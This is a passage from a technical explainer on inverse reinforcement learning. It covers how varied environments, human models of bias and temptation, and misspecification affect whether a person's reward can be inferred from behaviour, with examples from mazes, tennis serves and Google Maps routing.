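With a limited number of demonstrations, passing the rank test is not enough. Suppose that instead of swapping the streets, the council makes each turn lead to the wrong place one time in twenty. The second equation becomes x + 0.9y = 0.9, and the two equations still have just one solution. But the walker now turns right 71.1 percent of the time instead of 73.1, while someone who cared only about turning right would stay at 73.1. Separating these by two standard errors takes about 2,000 walks, compared with four after a full swap.

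Cao and colleagues had noted that nearly redundant equations magnify errors in the estimated policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures the problem by the angles between the undetermined directions of the two settings. If x and y are the axes of a graph, the original and swapped junctions have undetermined directions at right angles. For the original and unreliable junctions, the angle is only 3 degrees. Principal angles extend this idea to rewards with many numbers. The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward is invisible everywhere, so the second smallest, θ, is the one that matters. If the demonstrator's behaviour in both settings is within ε of optimal for the fitted reward, the loss from using that reward in any new setting is at most

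ε / (c sin²(θ/2))

where c depends on the environment and the strength of the entropy bonus. For small angles, halving the angle makes the bound four times as large.

In the paper's two-state example, the demonstrator wants to be in one of the states, but her actions have no effect on where she goes in one setting and almost none in a second. This pair of settings passes the rank test, yet a reward with the sign reversed, which is higher in the other state, fits her behaviour perfectly in the first setting and almost perfectly in the second. In a third setting, where her actions do matter, a policy trained on the reversed reward performs very poorly.

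The paper also tested the theory in a windy grid, with one demonstrator in a north wind and another in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two settings less alike, and the fitted rewards transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with the controls rearranged. With only one setting, a related bound guarantees a small loss in new settings whose undetermined directions are close to those of the original.

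### Looking for the setting where the estimate would fail

When the analyst can alter the surroundings, one way to choose the alterations is to look for the setting in which the current estimate of the reward should do worst, as Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) do in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method keeps a set of plausible rewards and, for each candidate setting, finds the policy with the smallest expected loss over that set. It then collects demonstrations in the setting where that loss is largest.

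One experiment used a maze with three goals and some patches of lava, where the program could move the obstacles. After three rounds with two demonstrations each, the program had found all three goals and most of the lava. In a single fixed maze, the demonstrator always walked to the nearest goal, so the other two stayed unknown. Randomly generated mazes did not reveal all the goals either.

For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues extended AIRL to several settings by learning one shared state-only reward and a separate shaping term for each setting. Every method received 50 demonstrations. The table gives the scores in new settings, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 100. The scores in all but the last column come from new policies trained on the learned reward.

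| Task | Chosen settings | Random settings | One setting | Cloning, one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| Half-cheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

On the hopper and half-cheetah, all of the improvement came from using several settings, not from choosing them carefully. Careful choice did help in the maze and perhaps on the swimmer, though there the cloned policy beat every learned reward by a wide margin. The maze also provides a clean test for ambiguity. Extra demonstrations in one setting brought no significant improvement, whereas demonstrations in newly chosen settings raised the score until it levelled off at about 25 demonstrations.

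### Measuring what a setting can reveal

Villin and colleagues choose settings by how much information they provide about the reward, which they assume is a weighted sum of known features. For each setting they compute H, the matrix of second derivatives of the soft-optimal value with respect to the weights. For a change to the weights in direction d, dᵀHd measures how strongly behaviour in that setting responds. If this number is zero, demonstrations in that setting provide no information about that direction, however many there are.

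With x and y as the weights, a choice at the original junction gives information 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 about a change in x alone, and 0 about raising x and lowering y by the same amount. A choice at the swapped junction gives the same information about a change in x alone, but 0 about raising x and y by the same amount.

Information from successive demonstrations adds up. A setting's *information gain* is the largest ratio, over all directions, of what one more demonstration there would reveal to what the analyst already has. After nine walks at the original junction and one at the swapped junction, a further walk has a gain of 1/9 at the original and 1 at the swapped one. The next observation should therefore be at the swapped junction. (The experiments used a variant that takes all directions into account, not just the one with the largest ratio.)

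The difficulty is that H depends on the demonstrator's true reward, which is what the analyst wants to learn. A poor early estimate could direct attention to the wrong places, so the method has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, observe the demonstrator in each available setting in turn, until the estimated reward is close enough to give reliable values of H.
2. After that, refit the reward after each round, recompute every setting's information gain, and observe next where the gain is highest.

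If the warm-up is long enough and takes up no more than half the demonstrations, Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in any new setting is at most about

d⋆ d_U / N + g⊥ B²

up to constants and logarithmic factors. N is the number of demonstrations, d_U is the number of independent directions that at least one available setting can reveal, and d⋆ is an effective dimension that also allows for noise in the demonstrations. B limits the size of the weights. The quantity g⊥ measures how much behaviour in the new setting depends on directions that none of the available settings can reveal.

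The first term is the error from having few demonstrations, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is a bias due to ambiguity, and it doesn't depend on N. Observing the settings in a better order can reduce the first term, but only a different collection of settings can reduce the second. The second term is zero for a new setting that depends only on revealed directions.

### What active choice achieved

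Villin and colleagues tested the method in random worlds with 20 states, five actions and ten available settings. In the "uniform" collections, all pairs of settings differed to about the same degree. In the "arbitrary" ones, some settings were nearly redundant and others were very unlike the rest. Each method received 100 demonstrations, and the researchers then measured its loss in 1,000 unseen settings. The table shows the worst of those losses, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs (lower is better).

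| Method | Uniform collection | Arbitrary collection |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| All settings in rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Behavioural cloning, one setting | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL, one setting | 18.2 | 24.4 |

In both collections, IRL in one fixed setting did worse than copying, even though coping with new conditions is the usual reason for inferring a reward. One plausible explanation is that a policy trained on an ambiguous reward is optimised to collect any reward the fit has misplaced, while a cloned policy only repeats the old behaviour. The test was also fairly favourable to copying, because every action in every state had its own reward, and an action with a high immediate reward keeps some of its value even when it leads to a different state.

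In the arbitrary collection, rotating through all ten settings scored 19.6, barely better than a clone trained on only one, because many of the demonstrations came from settings that added little new information. Active choice concentrated on the settings that transferred well to the others and on the most isolated one. In the uniform collection, active choice used the settings about equally often, so its advantage over rotation was small.

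The warm-up, which the proof requires, made the results slightly worse. Calculating the full order of observation before seeing any demonstrations worked surprisingly well. The best version scored 12.6 in the arbitrary collection, against 12.4 for the same criterion with updates after each demonstration. Planning ahead could be useful when the demonstrator is available only once, or when the settings take a long time to prepare.

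Active choice had a greater advantage in a set of 100 mazes. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that rotation reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

It often picked mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. This is surprising because Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes provide no information at all, and Villin co-wrote both papers. The soft-optimal model explains the result. In a solvable maze, the demonstrator heads for a goal and reveals little about the cells she passes by. If she can't reach a goal but has room to move, under this model she wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than another. Many false rewards predict that she would linger somewhere, so her wandering rules them out.

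This probably would not work with people. Someone shut in a maze with no way out might search for a hidden door, or sit down and wait. If the person sat down, an analyst who treated the behaviour as soft-optimal would conclude that the person liked that spot.

The experiments have other considerable limits. The largest of these worlds had 49 states, and the program could compute the optimal policy exactly in every setting. The demonstrator was a program whose degree of randomness was exactly what the method assumed. Villin and colleagues suggest using neural-network rewards with a linear last layer for larger problems, but have not tested this.

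### When the new setting is known

Sometimes the analyst can't choose where to observe but knows where the learned reward will be used. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using expert demonstrations from one setting and ordinary records of what actions lead to in another. The obvious procedure fits the reward, then plans with it as if it were exact, so any error in the fitted reward carries over into the plan. Their method solves the equations for both settings together, which cancels the main effect of such errors but can't cancel errors caused by too little data about the dynamics.

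The coupled method was tested on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight possible treatments. With 2,500 demonstrated episodes, it cut the squared error in the predicted values of the patients' states from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss of the resulting treatment policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The method is therefore much more useful for predicting how well patients will do than for deciding how to treat them.

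The coupled method doesn't resolve the ambiguity, so Hao and colleagues choose one of the rewards that fit by fixing the reward for giving no treatment, which is an anchor assumption. Good performance in one known setting is also weak evidence that the learned reward is accurate. A variant of their method had a squared error in the reward of 18.6, compared with 4.8 for the main version, yet the two policies had the same loss.

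*ConTraIRL* deals with new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a robot that has run fast on a dry floor and slowly on a wet one might now have to run fast on a wet floor. The method represents the dynamics and the goal separately, and in new combinations it achieved 93 to 97 percent of the demonstrator's score for four simulated robots.

Those scores depended heavily on a sample of the demonstrator's states from the new combination. For the half-cheetah, the method achieved 95 percent of the demonstrator's score with a fifth of the states from one demonstration, 53 percent with a tenth, and 4 percent with none. A method that matched the demonstrator's states without learning an explicit reward scored 90 percent with the same fifth. This is good evidence for adapting a learned reward with a little new data, but not for using it without any. The program also received labels for the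 dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task, which people's everyday behaviour doesn't come with.

### Changing conditions, changing people

For people, the dynamics change when their actions lead to or require something different, such as when bus fares go up, a road closes, the council bans parking near the school, or someone breaks an ankle. Rolland and colleagues point out that their results apply equally to one person in changing surroundings and to several people in different surroundings, provided the reward stays fixed.

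In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so patterns estimated under the old policy are a poor guide to behaviour under the new one. Cao and colleagues cite his critique as a reason to look for the actual reward instead of any reward that fits the observed behaviour.

The most useful changes separate considerations that normally go together. Suppose roadworks close Anna's leafy short cut for two weeks, leaving her a quick route by the main road and a slow one through the park. Her choices in those two weeks may reveal more about her taste for trees than ten years of ordinary commutes. Even a small change can help if it affects the trade-off in question. A bridge closure that made every route five minutes longer would reveal almost nothing about how she weighs trees against time.

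A change in someone's circumstances may also change what she wants. A broken ankle makes Anna slower, which changes the dynamics, but it also makes each step hurt, which changes the reward for walking. A fare rise leaves her with less money, so she may start to care more about small savings. After a few weeks of detours through the park, she may have grown fond of it. The analyst needs large differences between settings to resolve the ambiguity, but the larger the difference, the harder it is to believe that her reward stayed the same.

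Suppose the walker at the junction has lost interest in G by the time the streets swap, so she turns each way half the time. The equations become x + y = 1 and y − x = 0, so x = y = 0.5. This reward fits both sets of walks perfectly, but it gives turning right a value of 0.5, although she has never liked turning right. If both streets later led to G, the reward would predict right turns 62 percent of the time, even though she is indifferent.

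Observing her in that third setting would expose the mistake, because no single pair of numbers fits all three. An analyst who suspects that goals have shifted should observe behaviour in more settings than the rank test requires and check whether one reward can explain it all. If no single reward can, the analyst still won't know whether her goals changed or the soft-optimal model was wrong to begin with. Observing her again under the original conditions would help detect a lasting change, but not a preference that changes with the conditions.

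## Modelling the person whose behaviour is observed

The soft-optimal model is partly a human model, which connects what Anna wants to what she does. Nobody can infer a reward from behaviour without some model of this kind. The one in MaxEnt IRL assumes that Anna knows the town, plans ahead correctly and makes mistakes at random, with mistakes rarer the more reward they lose her. For example, she makes a mistake that loses her 5 units of reward about once for every 150 times she gets it right.

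Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the maximum-entropy model as one of the three models that most IRL methods use. The other two are perfect choice and Boltzmann rationality, in which a person makes random mistakes now but plans as if she will make none later. All three are very simple, and data from real people differ observably from data simulated with them.

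### Habits and false beliefs that look like wants

Suppose a passage behind the church would save Anna four minutes, but she thinks it is a dead end. If each minute of walking costs her one point, the model predicts that she will skip the passage on fewer than 2 percent of mornings. She skips it on all 200 recorded mornings. Random mistakes can't plausibly explain that, so fitting the model to her behaviour changes the reward instead. If the reward has a separate number for every street, the passage gets a large penalty, as though she found it frightening. If the reward has only a weight on minutes, the fitted weight is too small, as though she hardly minded walking. When a neighbour tells her about the passage and she starts using it every day, both rewards predict the wrong route.

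This failure is usually called misspecification, meaning that the model of the human is false. It isn't overfitting, because more walks from before the neighbour's tip wouldn't shrink the penalty on the passage and would only make the analyst more certain of it. It isn't ambiguity either, because even if the analyst's other assumptions leave just one reward that fits, that reward is wrong.

A lapse can cause either overfitting or misspecification. If Anna once missed her turning because she was on the phone, the error is noise, and its effect will shrink as more walks are observed. If she rings her sister every Friday and misses the turning each time, a reward that can depend on the day of the week will include a preference for the next street on Fridays. A simpler reward can't represent that preference, so its poor fit to her Fridays at least gives the analyst a warning, which is missing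 when the flexible reward fits them perfectly.

### The doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a woman choosing where to eat in a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. She sets off on the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If the branches are equally good, this is a mistake whatever she prefers. If she wanted the café, she stopped too soon, and if she wanted doughnuts, the other branch was nearer to where she started.

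Their explanation is temptation. In hyperbolic discounting, a common model of impatience, a person multiplies the value of anything that is d steps away by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how impatient she is. With k = 1 and steps of a day, she would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow, but would also rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

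The same reversal can happen to a diner on her way to lunch. A doughnut is worth 4 to her as she eats it, and a meal at the café is worth 10, which she feels one step after eating. She discounts each value by dividing it by one plus the number of steps until she feels it. At the start, the nearer of two doughnut shops is three steps away and the café is six. The doughnut is then worth 4/4 = 1 to her and the café 10/8 = 1.25, so she heads for the café. Her route passes the other doughnut shop. At its door, the doughnut is worth 4 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in. Another diner with the same tastes who foresaw this might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

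Someone who likes doughnuts best could behave the same way if she preferred that branch or didn't know the nearer one was open. MaxEnt IRL with a flexible reward would infer some version of this explanation, because its model of human behaviour doesn't include temptation. Evans and colleagues instead wrote a program that uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness, given the observed walks.

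In one test the diner ate doughnuts on two days and took the long way round to the café on the third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the third day as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 percent thought she preferred the café. This is weak support for the agreement Evans and colleagues report between people and the program, because their margin of error of 7 points includes an even split. The program's estimate also rose when its starting assumptions made very random behaviour less likely.

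Two other experiments show how much an observer's explanation depends on what the observer already knows. In one, 120 people learned that the diner knew the town and saw her go to the café twice before the trip on which she stopped for doughnuts. They rated temptation as the best explanation for the stop. In the other, people without this background favoured explanations based on false beliefs or on a liking for that particular shop. The program's results were similar, because temptation explains the walk only if the café is better than the doughnut by the right amount. If the café is much better, she walks past the shop, and if it is worse, she never sets out for the café.

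Further observations could help choose between these explanations, since a doughnut lover who knows the town would go straight to the nearer shop. But this works only because Evans and colleagues considered just a few ways people go wrong.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an analyst who assumes nothing about how people make mistakes. They model a person as a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The analyst sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

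To remove any doubt about sampling error, they suppose that the analyst already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Suppose also, for simplicity, that Anna always turns left at the church. At least three simple pairs explain it:

| Planner | Reward | Predicted turn |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for left, 0 for right | Left |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for left, 0 for right | Left |
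| Turns left whatever the reward | 0 for both | Left |

The same construction works at every corner, so each pair reproduces everything Anna does. In fact, every reward fits her behaviour, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour.

The most sensible account of Anna might be that she likes trees, hates waiting and plans a little carelessly. A second account reverses the sign of every reward and gives her a planner that reverses the signs back before planning. On this account she hates trees and loves waiting, but reliably does the opposite of what would suit her. Both accounts predict the same behaviour in this town and in every other, so we can't distinguish them by moving a wall or closing a bridge, though such changes can resolve the ambiguity when the human model is fixed. An assistant that relied on the second account would steer her into traffic,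 because on that account she loves waiting.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits Anna's behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not help

An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument goes as follows:

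1. Any pair that fits can be turned into Anna's policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. Those pairs are therefore almost as simple as possible.
3. Reversing the signs in a sensible pair also takes very little code, so the sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.
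4. A sensible pair contains information that the policy doesn't, namely which of Anna's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. It is therefore more complex than the pairs in the table.

The first three steps depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair is written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express operations such as "pick the largest" briefly, which seems fair. Simplicity still fails to identify the sensible pair if we count a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring a simple reward or a simple planner separately doesn't help either, because each pair in the table has one or the other.

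The fourth step is only a conjecture, supported by evidence that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. People also disagree about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Bias is also hard to measure. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to contain the right numbers for all such effects.

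A reasonable objection to the conjecture is that the shortest program that reproduces everything Anna would do might contain something like her wants and her way of planning, because those produce her behaviour. The sensible pair would then be only slightly more complex than the policy. But that would only make it as simple as the pairs in the table, and it would still be no simpler than its own opposite. So it is doubtful that simplicity favours the *wrong* answer, but the claim that simplicity can't be relied on to find the right one doesn't depend on the fourth step.

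### What could settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the analyst has to add *normative assumptions* about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, because observation alone can't supply them. They compare this to Hume's point that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be. One modest assumption would be that people get what they want more often than chance would allow. This rules out the explanation that the diner hates everything she eats, but it doesn't settle whether she likes doughnuts or gives in to temptation. Even the temptation explanation involves a judgement that her view from a distance is her real preference and her view at the shop door is a lapse.

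People infer each other's wants every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. A machine could presumably learn these assumptions from human judgements, much as Evans and colleagues used people's answers as their standard, but it would also learn the disagreements. People's judgements of their own values can change with even the order of the questions, so asking Anna doesn't give a fixed answer either.

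Evidence other than choices may help more. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Either she wants to win his money, or she is attracted to him and wants him to win. Alice could be modelled as a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, or as one that estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below half. Both programs call, but anyone who reads the code can see which version of Alice wants the money.

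This avoids the theorem, which assumes that the analyst sees only the policy. But the code is informative only if a variable named "chance of winning" actually tracks the chance of winning, and nothing in a human brain is labelled. What people say about themselves is easier to collect, but speech is also behaviour. The diner's statement that she regrets the doughnut is evidence of a lapse only if we assume that people usually mean what they say about their regrets.

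### How wrong can the human model be?

The practical worry is a model of Anna that is only roughly right, such as one that assumes soft optimality when she is sensible but has a few fixed habits, rather than one that assumes she does the opposite of what she wants. Skalse and Abate study this case with unlimited data. The analyst assumes one rule for how rewards produce behaviour, but the person follows another. The analyst then fits a reward that makes the assumed rule produce the observed policy. Skalse and Abate call the assumed rule robust if, for every possible true reward, the fitted reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one.

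*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, by this standard, the only harmless error in the soft-optimal model is a wrong weight on randomness. The Boltzmann model is similar. A wrong weight is harmless because it only rescales the fitted reward.

An error in the weight is sure to preserve the ranking of what matters to a person only if the weight is wrong by the same factor everywhere. Suppose one choice on Anna's walk matters 2 units to her and a later one matters 3, but by then she is tired and twice as erratic. She gets the first choice right 88 percent of the time and the second 82 percent. An analyst who assumes she is equally careful throughout infers that they matter 2 and 1.5 units. If an assistant relying on these estimates could secure only one of them for her, it would pick the wrong one.

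A yes-or-no standard can't separate small errors from large ones, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error with a STARC distance, which ignores harmless differences between rewards. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

Part of the reason is that the distance also ignores the overall size of the reward. Suppose a walker slightly prefers the right-hand street and would take it 50.5 percent of the time, but a faint habit lowers this to 49.5 percent. The fitted reward then favours the left-hand street. After rescaling, it is the exact opposite of the true reward, so the distance between them is as large as possible, even though her behaviour changed by only one percentage point. The mistake hardly matters to her, because she barely cares which street she takes. It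 would matter if an assistant later sacrificed much of something she did care about to satisfy the fitted preference, or if the same small difference in reward determined a much more important choice elsewhere.

In 2022, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed that a small bias in behaviour, chosen to do the most damage, can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But they also proved that, under further assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. This second result is much more hopeful, since people's real habits are presumably not chosen to mislead.

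Skalse and Abate object to those assumptions. Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between two lists of rewards, which can be tiny even when the rewards rank policies in opposite orders. They also assume that a single reward fits best, and many of their results need "strong log-concavity", meaning that the probability of the observed behaviour must fall at some minimum rate as the reward moves away from the best fit in any direction. Behaviour at the junction with G and D breaks this condition because many rewards fit it equally well. Walks from both before and after the streets swap leave only one best-fitting reward, so the condition can hold if the rewards stay within limits. The hopeful result is therefore most relevant to an analyst who has already dealt with the ambiguity by varying the conditions or using a reward with few weights.

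Some mistakes in the human model are worse than others. An analyst can be wrong about which options a person was choosing between, and Skalse and Abate, citing work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, report that the effects are sometimes catastrophic. The analyst makes this mistake with Anna by thinking she is rejecting the passage behind the church, an option she doesn't know she has.

### Learning the biases from data

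If no simple model of people is accurate, the analyst could try to learn the model along with the reward. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using a neural network as the planner. The network takes in a reward and produces a policy, and training adjusts it until its policies match the demonstrator's, biases included.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine both a person's reward and how they turn it into actions, so inferring both requires a further assumption. Shah and colleagues tested two. The first is that the analyst knows the true reward for some tasks. A neural network learns from those tasks how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions, and the analyst then uses it to infer the rewards for the remaining tasks. The second is that the demonstrator is close to noisily rational. The analyst first trains the network to plan as a noisily rational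 agent would, then adjusts the network and the reward together to fit the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann called the approach a promising first try. A learned planner could give better rewards than a wrong assumption about the demonstrator's bias, but this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network that only approximates planning.

A flexible planner also adds another way to overfit. When the human model is fixed, a flexible reward treats Anna's mistakes as things she wants. When the planner is flexible too, the program can also make the opposite error and explain away her real preferences as mistakes. Suppose she takes Mill Lane because she likes its old houses. A reward for old houses explains this, but so does a planner that tends to drift down Mill Lane, and which one the program finds may depend on where training starts.

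### Demonstrators who are still learning or never get it right

Some demonstrators improve as the analyst watches, like the film viewer who hasn't yet discovered thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove what an analyst can learn from such a person under two models of how the person learns. In one, the viewer's average loss per evening shrinks towards zero, measured against always choosing the best genre. The analyst can then do nearly as well as the viewer by guessing that her latest choice is her favourite. The total loss from these guesses exceeds hers by at most one unit.

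Nothing more can be recovered in general under that model. Once the viewer settles on thrillers, her choices no longer show whether she finds comedies almost as good or can't stand them, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee to recover such differences. The reward function behind the successful guess assigns all the reward to whatever she did last, so it is another copy of her behaviour. It is good enough for recommending a film tonight, but of little use if thrillers disappear from the catalogue.

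In the other model, her estimates of each genre converge on the truth, but she keeps choosing somewhat at random, in the soft-optimal way. This continuing randomness makes her tastes measurable, because the share of evenings she gives to each genre comes to reflect how much she likes it compared with the others. The analyst can average over the whole record, since her confused early choices make up an ever smaller part of it. The analyst must also know how random her choices are and the sum of the rewards over all the genres, because behaviour can't reveal their overall level.

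Some demonstrators never become good at the task. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that mistakes are random. Their method needs only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result, and it keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. Suppose Ben always takes route A and falls at most 0.1 short, while Carla always takes route B and falls at most 0.3 short. A third route, C, may then be better than both, but it can beat A by at most 0.1 and B by at most 0.3.

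Each new demonstrator can only narrow the set of rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that a new one is certain to narrow it if the limit on her loss is smaller than

(share of her behaviour that is new) / (number of state–action pairs already covered)

when all the rewards add up to 1. If the existing records cover 50 pairs and the newcomer spends a fifth of her time outside them, her limit has to be below 0.004. That is strict, though it is a sufficient condition and a looser limit may also help. With enough variety among the demonstrators, the set can shrink to the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if nobody ever demonstrated anything close to that policy.

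MaxEnt IRL can fail in the same situation. The paper constructs datasets on which its own method's guaranteed error is arbitrarily small while the MaxEnt reward's error stays fixed, even when the analyst allows each demonstrator a different level of randomness. This happens because maximum likelihood tends to give high reward to whatever people do often, and a group of imperfect people may often do the wrong thing.

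The analyst still has to set the limits. If Ben loses 0.2 and the analyst writes down 0.1, the method may rule out the true reward. If the analyst writes down 0.9 to be safe, the method keeps almost every reward. For a task with a score, someone could estimate these losses from past results, but estimating how far Anna falls short of her own values requires knowing those values. The method still needs a human model, though a much weaker one than MaxEnt IRL needs.

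### Wanting something or believing something

Many apparent mistakes come from false beliefs. Suppose Anna can take the footbridge, worth 0, or Station Road, worth +1 when the gates are up, and she takes Station Road 27 percent of the time. Under the soft-optimal model, Station Road must then be worth about −1 to her on average. Perhaps she knows that the gates are down one morning in five and hates waiting, so that a closure is worth −9:

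0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1

Or perhaps a closure is worth only −4 to her, but she believes the gates are down two mornings in five:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1

Watching her on ordinary mornings, however many, cannot distinguish these explanations, but telling her the true figure could. If she hates waiting, her choices won't change. If she was misinformed and believes the new figure, she will start taking Station Road half the time.

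Rawat and Rust treat a person's beliefs about where actions lead as part of the identification problem. In a world with ten states and five actions, where the policy already provides too few numbers to determine the rewards, these beliefs add another 450 unknowns. Economists usually remove these unknowns by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without an explicit model of the dynamics, make the same assumption implicitly, and Rawat and Rust consider it dubious.

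When the reward is known, researchers can instead infer a person's beliefs from their behaviour. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, did this for professional tennis players choosing whether to serve to the receiver's left, right or body. They assumed the reward was winning the service game, and estimated how often each serve direction won the point, given the score and the directions of the previous two serves.

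Overfitting was a serious risk because a model with a free parameter for every situation would have needed 4,536 of them for each pair of players. The researchers therefore used a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters, and settled on 44. They also repeated the calculations with many plausible values of the estimated probabilities, to check that their results didn't come from estimation error.

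Most of the top players could apparently have won more often by serving in different directions. By the paper's estimates, the best serving strategy would have raised Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent, if Djokovic didn't adapt. Tennis scoring magnifies small improvements, so a server who wins 55 percent of points instead of 50 wins 62.3 percent of games.

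Anderson and colleagues then asked whether the players were bad at choosing or wrong about the odds. In most cases, the best-fitting model had the server trying to win the current point and choosing almost perfectly, given mistaken beliefs about how well each serve works. They conclude that false beliefs cause most of the loss, rather than an inability to optimise.

An analyst who didn't know the aim of tennis, and who assumed that professionals know the odds, could fit the same serves with a reward for hitting the ball in particular directions. That reward could fit the serves very well, even though it would describe players who care about something other than winning.

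Several earlier studies, including one from 2023 with nearly 500,000 serves, conflict with the tennis result. They found that serves to the left and right win equally often, as they should if players choose well. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference to their own analysis, which includes serves to the body and treats the whole game as one connected problem. Their conclusion about beliefs also depends on restricting the form those beliefs can take and on assuming that players care only about winning the game, when some may also be saving energy for the next set.

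Tennis is still an unusually favourable case, because the rules define what counts as winning. Rawat and Rust write that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited reasoning ability, or on telling whether their poor choices come from bad planning or false beliefs. One approach they describe assumes that attention takes effort, and estimates how strongly people want to avoid that effort together with their rewards. Anna, for example, may know that the gates have a timetable but have decided that it isn't worth looking up.

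## Using a reward when several fit equally well

Even with varied settings and a sensible human model, an analyst will usually find several rewards that fit Anna's walks. How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Any of them can be used to predict next week's walks in the same town, because they all predict the same behaviour. To plan her route after a bridge closes, the analyst needs a reward that is right about the choices the closure creates. To judge what would be good for her, the analyst must also decide which of her choices were mistakes and compare situations she never chose between.

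### Predicting behaviour in the same setting

Google Maps is the largest published example of this use. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how a Google team fitted the rewards on a road network with about 200 million states. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that the 16 to 24 percent gain in route quality is relative. It is the increase in the share of trips on which the suggested route exactly matches the one the traveller took. For cars worldwide, that share rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent. The baseline was a hand-tuned rule that picks the fastest route after adding penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

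The largest model could easily overfit, because it has a separate adjustable number for every road segment, 360 million in all. The team started these numbers at zero and penalised their absolute values, so a road with few recorded trips keeps a reward close to the one its general features give it. The team split two weeks of trips by date, fitting on one part and evaluating on the other. The table gives the results for cars in nine metropolitan areas. "Loss" is the average negative log-probability of the route the driver took (lower is better).

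| Reward | Exact matches | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned rule | 42.7% | none |
| Weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 3.9 |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 3.6 |
| One number per segment | 49.3% | 26.7 |
| Neural network plus one number per segment | 50.3% | 2.9 |

Most of the gain came from the numbers for individual segments. Those numbers can't be mostly noise, because the gain shows up on trips from other dates. The reward in the fourth row picked the right route more often than the neural network did, but its loss shows that it gave far lower probabilities to the routes people took. Exact matches depend only on which route is ranked first, so they can improve while the predicted probabilities get much worse.

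The evaluation trips also used the same roads as the training trips, so they can't show whether the reward applies to other roads. The same reward is used for every destination, but the team fitted a separate one for each region, and each did worse outside its own region. They attribute this to local preferences, though differences in map data quality could have the same effect.

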